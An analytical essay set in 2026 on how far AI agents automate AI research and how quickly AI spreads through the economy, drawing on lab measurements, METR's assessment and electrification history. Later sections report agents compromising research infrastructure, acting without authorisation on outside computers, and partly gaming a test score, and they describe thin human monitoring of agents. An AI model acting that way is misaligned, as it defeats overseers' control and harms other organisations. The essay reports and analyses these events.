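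A fairly unreliable system can still complete long projects if someone or something can tell whether each step worked. Suppose a project has ten steps and a system gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It will complete the project without an error only about 11 per cent of the time. But if failures are spotted after each step and the system can retry them, it will need 12.5 attempts on average to complete all ten steps.

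Programming suits machines because running a program often shows whether it works. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company counts only lines merged to production that it can trace to Claude. Other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines, so people typed only part of the remainder. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Neither figure measures the important decisions engineers make without writing code, such as what Claude should build and which versions to reject.

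Anthropic also gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, so they don't mean that real training could run 52 times faster. But they do show that the machine is far ahead of people on this task, in which someone else sets the goal and success is measured by how fast the code runs.

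OpenAI makes a broader claim in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, which announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". This is a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. OpenAI bases this claim on its own measurements. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each working day of human labour, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

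OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The longest work in OpenAI's definition takes a few days, and the published figures give little evidence of how independently the system handles it. Human interns also need help, so the system may still fit the description of an intern.

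### Research without a score

Most tests of AI research give the machine a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to find out what happens without one. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has changed in ways that could mislead a model. Each paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as if it were a conference submission.

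Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. They did all the engineering except for fixing one bug in the software that ran them, which people had to do. When Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators beforehand what would happen, nine of the eleven who answered wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

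The papers were bad, however, and scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Both reviewers objected to badly chosen data and experiments and found the writing very hard to follow. In the study of tables, the agent tested a few possible warning signals inside the model, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches. The agents did worse once those ideas ran into difficulty. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too soon and moved on to less interesting ones. Neither ever started over, although they had plenty of time, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

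This is almost the reverse of Sullivan's picture of chip design, in which computers took over evaluation and left people free to come up with ideas. Here the machines produced respectable ideas but could not identify the ones worth another week of work.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the study of tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. This agent found a realistic dataset, which was an improvement, but otherwise failed in much the same ways. It also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

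Two research questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach because they had answered the same questions themselves. Some leading members of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, as they openly acknowledge. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had restricted the model's ability to do AI research. Still, the faults were basic enough that a different reviewer would probably have rejected the papers too.

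An Anthropic experiment published in April 2026 had a much better outcome. It concerned alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured the performance of the weak model by itself and of the strong model after training on correct answers. The aim was to close as much of the gap between these scores as possible by training the strong model using only the weak model's guidance. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent, designing every experiment themselves and sharing their findings.

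The agents worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times what two people would work in a week, although the $18,000 of computing they used is little by the standards of AI research. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the agents had partly found a way to do well on this particular test.

The score probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. Anthropic's agents could try something, see whether the score went up, and try again. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had to decide for themselves whether a disappointing result meant the idea was wrong or the experiment was too weak to test it.

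### Choosing problems and judging results

Anthropic has tried to measure this kind of judgement. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had Claude models propose a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the human's choice or the model's was better. It preferred the model's choice 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

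Anthropic chose only moments where the person had made a poor choice, so this result does not show that the models are better overall. Anthropic also tried 127 moments where the person's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If these rates held for research in general, Mythos Preview would match the researchers only if they made poor choices in about two-thirds of their decisions. The models' improvement over five months is more impressive than the level they reached, and it is reasonable to expect further improvement.

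AI systems already have some skill at judging finished work. Anthropic calculated that an automatic reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its public website. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, programs that reviewed the agents' drafts found many of the same faults as the human experts. But they listed fatal objections alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding qualifications instead of changing course. The reviewers' skill is also hard to judge. The agents' own review program correctly never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but a program that rejected everything would have done the same.

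A reliable automatic judge of research would be extremely valuable, because developers could use its scores to train other systems. Open-ended research would then become more like the tasks at which machines already excel. But if the judge had a weakness, training would also teach those systems to exploit it.

Anthropic argues that choosing problems may matter less than people think. It says that great new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It also suggests that research taste may be another ability that machines lack at first and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. The argument about incremental work is plausible, but it is easier to see what breaks than to judge whether a new training method is worth a month of an entire company's computers. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how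 much of the work at leading AI companies depends on the open-ended research they tested. If the share is small, machines could take over most AI development even if they still can't write a decent conference paper.

### Running the organisation

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an "R&D Automation Index" in September 2026 to track how the company divides its research between people and Claude. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at level 3 an AI system "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

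By this measure, Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work, and was fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The company acknowledges that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

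The rise is probably real, but its size is hard to interpret. Work counts as AI-led only after it passes the threshold between two levels, so a modest improvement in many similar tasks could produce a big jump. The scale also treats all supervision alike, whether a person spends a day checking Claude's plan or approves it in ten seconds.

People already cannot supervise AI agents in detail. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. A monitoring program checks their actions in advance, and another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. People see about 50 of these. The monitors look for dangerous behaviour, not bad science, but the numbers give some idea of how little of the agents' work anybody reads. Hanson and Sullivan may be right that people could understand this work, but it would take them a great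 deal of time.

People still make the large decisions. OpenAI says its staff choose what to research, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning accounts for only a tiny fraction of the text its agents produce. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and its researchers had to reorganise their work around new restrictions.

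The most thorough outside examination so far took place at Anthropic between August and October 2026. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed staff and used internal data, including results from unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. But staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR did see signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports.

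The co-growth argument predicts this up to a point, since people with better tools made better tools, and did so faster. But someone who expects machines to take over can reply that any gradual takeover would pass through a similar stage, so the speed-up doesn't distinguish between the two views. The limits on what the machines could do are more informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his full statement.

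Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to their models. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, criticizes the evidence about automated AI research for depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR's access is a clear improvement, but the companies still decide what the public may see.

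Employees' opinions are a poor substitute. In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the newest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be unaided. METR considered this very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and wording. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

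Vinge's sign about the shortage of scientists has partly come true. The companies no longer lack people to write code, since each researcher can call on several agents. But Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck and its employees now generate far more ideas and projects than it can pursue. The scarce employees are now those who can decide which projects to drop. Vinge's *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) lists a growing stock of inventions that people could make but don't as a possible symptom of progress levelling off. At Anthropic, this symptom has appeared during a period of rapid progress.

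### What would settle the question

Vinge proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers. Such teams did well for some years because the human partner could correct the computer's blind spots. Then chess programs became so strong that a human partner added little. A company could make the same comparison in research by randomly assigning similar projects, some to agents alone and some to agents with experienced researchers, and asking outside experts to judge the results without knowing which were which. If the agents did just as well alone across many open-ended projects, including at choosing the questions, the claim that tools cannot outgrow their makers would have failed in research, where it matters most. One brilliant machine-written paper would not be enough, since a developer can generate hundreds and publicise the best.

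Burkhead could still have answered that machines capable of this had "crossed over to our side". That answer rests on a definition, which no experiment can refute, but it would do little to reassure the researchers.

The view that machines can take over these skills is harder to refute, because its defenders can always wait for the next model, but they have made some forecasts. Chan and colleagues expect AI to do most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years, and OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If that date passed and agents were much better at every task that can be scored, but still abandoned good ideas too early and could not tell a weak experiment from a wrong hypothesis, the missed deadline alone would prove little. If several generations of models failed in the same way, it would be reasonable to conclude that the training methods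 that produced their other skills do not produce this kind of judgement.

How often people intervene may provide an earlier answer. If Burkhead and Sullivan are right about human beings, people will move from correcting agents on eight-hour tasks to correcting them on eight-week tasks, and then on longer ones, and their corrections will always matter. If machines are taking over, corrections will become rare on tasks of every length, and the remaining ones will stop improving the results. OpenAI already records interventions by task length, so it could publish the same figures every few months, along with how often the interventions helped.

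## Do institutions set the pace at which technology changes the world?

Even if machines took over all their developers' skills, their inventions would change ordinary life only as firms, governments and households adopted them, a process economists call diffusion. Max More thought in 1998 that a superintelligence would have to move at the pace of slower organisations, but he did not estimate that pace. Economic historians have measured how quickly earlier inventions spread, and both sides of the present debate cite electricity as an example.

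### The electric factory

Electricity spread slowly after the invention of the light bulb in 1879. In 1900 only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, a commentary on the work of the Stanford economist Paul David.

Productivity in American manufacturing rose late and suddenly, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999). Electricity's share of factory power reached just over 50 per cent in 1919 and nearly 80 per cent in 1929. For about three decades, productivity, measured as output relative to the labour and capital used, had grown by less than 1 per cent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 per cent a year. At 5 per cent a year, productivity doubles in about 14 years.

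In a steam-powered factory, an engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners who bought electric motors kept the shafts and used each motor to drive a group of machines, so the factory stayed much as it was. Owners could remove the shafts only when every machine had its own motor. They could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order materials passed through them, and alter one department without stopping the others.

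David and Wright give several reasons for the delay. It did not pay to replace an old factory that still worked. Power companies' prices fell substantially only after about 1914, partly because political changes had freed the companies from town governments' control and let them build regional networks. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier. Employers began to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. This suited the new factories, which were more vulnerable to disruption.

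Laws and labour markets therefore affected the timing, as did durable equipment and the price of power. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a general cause. But the factories and the labour market changed at the same time, so it is hard to tell how large a surge electricity would have produced by itself.

Part of the delay before a new technology affects the whole economy is arithmetic. An article from the IMF (2025) reports the economic historian Nicholas Crafts's finding that steam power raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, at first because the industries that used steam were such a small part of the economy. If an industry produces 2 per cent of a country's output and grows by 10 per cent a year, it adds only 0.2 percentage points to national growth. Even institutions eager to adopt the technology would not change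 this until the industry became larger.

David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used the history of electrification to explain why measured productivity was growing disappointingly slowly while microelectronics and communications advanced rapidly. He thought computers, like dynamos (electric generators), would take a long time to show their full effects. American productivity growth did pick up in the mid-1990s, but it slowed again about a decade later, whereas the surge of the 1920s began an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the comparison against critics who argued that electrification and computerisation had little in common.

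The comparison shows that an important technology can have little measurable effect for decades, but not that every technology must take so long. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, train the staff and raise the money. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises the view that very capable AI might do much of this work itself, by adapting to each organisation and learning on the job. On the opposing view, regulation, liability, infrastructure and the difficulty of changing organisations would delay AI however capable it became.

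Vinge told Sandberg in 1998 that new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that even owners with enormous investments in the old ones would have to adopt them. This fits AI software better than electric motors, since a customer can use a new model through an existing computer. But a law firm that charges by the hour has invested in a way of doing business, and it may not want a faster machine that reduces the hours it can bill.

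### AI as normal technology

In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known modern case for slow diffusion. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if its abilities improve rapidly. Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into four stages.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
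|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Studies of how much users gain | Capable systems may be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs have to change |

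Progress at one stage does not guarantee progress at the next. An AI system can pass the bar exam, for instance, but lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because machines would soon do better. Narayanan reports that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, although nobody has identified a skill in which radiologists clearly outperform AI. He suggests a job may be more than a set of tasks.

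Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) distinguishes making a technology available from getting people to use it well. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which is often cited as evidence that it spread unusually fast. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that these were curious early users, and that the number had apparently only doubled a year later. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which spend longer on a problem before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day.

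About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan puts the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, which corresponds to people getting a quarter more done in the hours when they used it. At that rate, they would have to use AI for 40 per cent of their working hours to raise productivity by 10 per cent.

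Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job. Earlier technology has already made many routine steps efficient, and regulation or other outside constraints slow the rest. In law, competition can cancel the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit prepare twice as many documents, neither may be better off, and the judge has twice as much to read.

They hold that human intelligence depends on mastery of tools, including AI, so improvements in AI will often make people more capable too. This is close to the co-growth argument, but it leads them to a more testable prediction, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially when those people work in teams with simple software. A clear and lasting win for AI would refute this prediction, while Burkhead's claim about people together with all their machines is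 one that no result could refute.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI researchers are nowhere near a runaway loop of self-improvement. They also deny that such a loop would lead to superintelligence, because outside obstacles would remain however much a machine improved its own design. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Their argument about slow diffusion therefore depends more on the argument about research than it first appears to.

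### The boldest users and the slowest step

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users of AI, but the boldest users will set the pace of change. The AI Futures Project also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years.

For example, Narayanan and Kapoor cited a program for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it, and took this as a sign that medicine would adopt AI slowly and carefully. According to the reply, a hospital that wanted such a program had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and retrain its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without asking anyone. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

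Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The AI Futures Project's figure is so different that the two must describe different groups of doctors or different kinds of use. Asking a chatbot an occasional question is also different from letting it decide. Still, the AI Futures Project is right that a tool can become common inside an institution that has never approved it.

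Whether bold or cautious users set the pace depends on whether they compete with one another or depend on one another. Suppose a hundred firms sell the same service and five of them halve their costs with AI. Those five can take customers from the rest, so the boldest firms determine how soon prices fall. But if a project needs permission from five offices in turn, and four of them begin to answer within a day, it still has to wait for the fifth. Selling software is mostly like the first case, while building a power station or testing a drug is mostly like the second.

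The AI Futures Project also thinks that AI companies, governments and armed forces are the only adopters that matter much. It argues that if AI companies use their own systems to reach superintelligence, those systems can then help to remove the other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut bureaucratic requirements. This would shorten regulatory delays more easily than physical ones. A persuasive system might get a factory approved in a week, but the builders would still have to pour the concrete and wait for it to set.

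Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so a machine that learned as efficiently would need far less road time. This is a good reason not to treat two decades as a fixed limit. But teenagers still need months of driving, and they start with many years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do.

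*AI is not normal technology* makes the simpler objection that effects that start gradually may not stay gradual. The history of electricity supports this. Manufacturers spent decades adding motors to old factories, and then productivity surged in nearly every industry within ten years.

### Social shear

Finney (1998) suggested that economic growth might be a poor measure of progress in an age of powerful computers. New ideas would leave the laboratories far faster than society could adopt them. He imagined a "social shear", in which some people pushed forward as fast as they could, others hung back, and others tried to hold society together. He added that shear strain often ends catastrophically.

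Hanson replied the same day that growth had long been like this. There had always been far more ideas than anyone could carry out, and how fast people could absorb changes had long been a limiting factor. Hanson was right that the backlog is old, but its size matters too. If laboratories produce 100 useful inventions a year and society absorbs 50, society falls behind by 50 a year. If AI raises the laboratories' output to 1,000 and society still absorbs 50, it falls behind by 950 a year, though anyone who measured only what society absorbed would see no change.

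Slow institutions support Burkhead's claim that new technology enters the economy step by step, but they complicate the co-growth argument by making it more likely that the people who use the newest machines will leave everyone else behind. Vinge told Sandberg that the result might be something like a "third world" spread through every country, perhaps city block by city block, with acute social strains.

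### Adoption and its results in 2026

Spending on AI has grown extremely fast. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in September 2026. Reuters, also citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

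Taken at face value, these last two figures add up to about 0.4 per cent of American annual output, so AI companies may still be where steam-powered industries were before 1830. If their revenue tripled every year, it would exceed that output in about five years. But this calculation, like Chislenko's about his son and the giraffe, assumes that early growth will continue at the same rate.

The number of firms using AI has grown more slowly. The share of American firms using it rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to US Census figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that rate, the share would take almost ten years to reach 80 per cent. But new technologies rarely spread at a constant rate, and a count of firms does not show how much each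 one uses AI. Revenue can multiply while the count rises slowly if existing customers use AI much more heavily.

Large companies have moved faster but have gained less than their spending might suggest. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

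David and Wright's history suggests that companies may be attaching agents to their old ways of working, as factory owners attached motors to their old shafts. But profits could also stay flat if agents were not worth their cost, or if competition forced companies to pass their savings on to customers. In that last case, AI might be doing plenty of good that McKinsey's figure does not measure.

The effect is easier to see in software because researchers can measure output at several stages. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, as MIT Sloan reported in September. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. If coding were 36 per cent of the work needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by about 30 per cent. Even if coding took no time, releases would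 rise by only about 56 per cent unless the rest of the work also got faster.

More powerful agents could remove some of that delay by testing and reviewing the code. But people would still have limited time for new programs, which would limit downloads. Burkhead had said that every product needs a market, and even a large number of unwanted programs would change little. Vinge, however, warned that anyone who expected economic returns to limit technology would have to ask "just who (or what)" was receiving them. If agents began to choose and buy software for their own work, human attention would limit sales much less.

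### Lasting unemployment

Vinge's sign, lasting technological unemployment, did not count workers who move to jobs in new industries. This matters because machines have often destroyed jobs without leaving large numbers of people permanently out of work. For example, most farm workers replaced by machinery, or at least their children, eventually found other jobs.

In a study known as "Canaries", the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues Chandar and Chen looked for early evidence of AI's effect on employment. Their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. It did not find the same shortfall across the workforce.

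This is a large gap, but it can open without mass dismissals. A firm that normally loses a fifth of its junior staff each year to departures and promotions will have 20 per cent fewer juniors after a year without hiring. The people it does not hire may find work in other occupations, which Vinge would have called jobs moving. Employers might also have cut junior posts for other reasons, such as high interest rates or overhiring in earlier years. To meet Vinge's test, the gap would have to last, spread to older and more experienced workers, and leave many of them without comparable work elsewhere.

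AI is a plausible cause of at least part of the gap. Junior staff often do clearly specified tasks that someone else checks, and these are the tasks at which agents have improved most. For now this fits the co-growth argument, since experienced workers keep their jobs and get better tools. But experienced workers start as juniors, so a profession that stopped training young people could, ten or twenty years later, have too few people who can judge the quality of its machines' work.

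### The developers' own pauses

In 2026, AI companies ran into an obstacle to quickly using their latest models, even though they should be the fastest to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project wrote that "no particular obstacle" prevented them from doing so, since they are lightly regulated and very good at using AI.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after AI agents, some of them still in training or testing, acted without authorisation, including on other organisations' computers. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, and *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains that the company kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.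 In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

These decisions show that a company can still stop its machines, even when it loses sales by doing so. Their effect on the overall pace depends on how long the halts last. If the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every four months, a two-week halt to all progress sets it back by about a ninth of a doubling. The September pause could have a larger effect, since OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

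In some of the incidents, agents did harm before their developers had released them to anyone, which also counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They wrote that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, and that society can therefore worry less about the speed of development. They could reply that running an agent inside a company is already deployment. Their principle would then hold, but laws and customs that apply when a product reaches the public would still come too late to prevent such harm.

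Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had said it was nowhere close. Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. He has a commercial interest in making AI sound powerful, but no obvious one in asking for outside evaluators and a slower pace, unless these limits would hurt his rivals more than they hurt Anthropic.

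A company that slows down alone risks losing ground to the others, and Vinge thought no government could stop the singularity for the same reason. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. Coordinating the pace would require more than these two companies. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, implied three days later that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.
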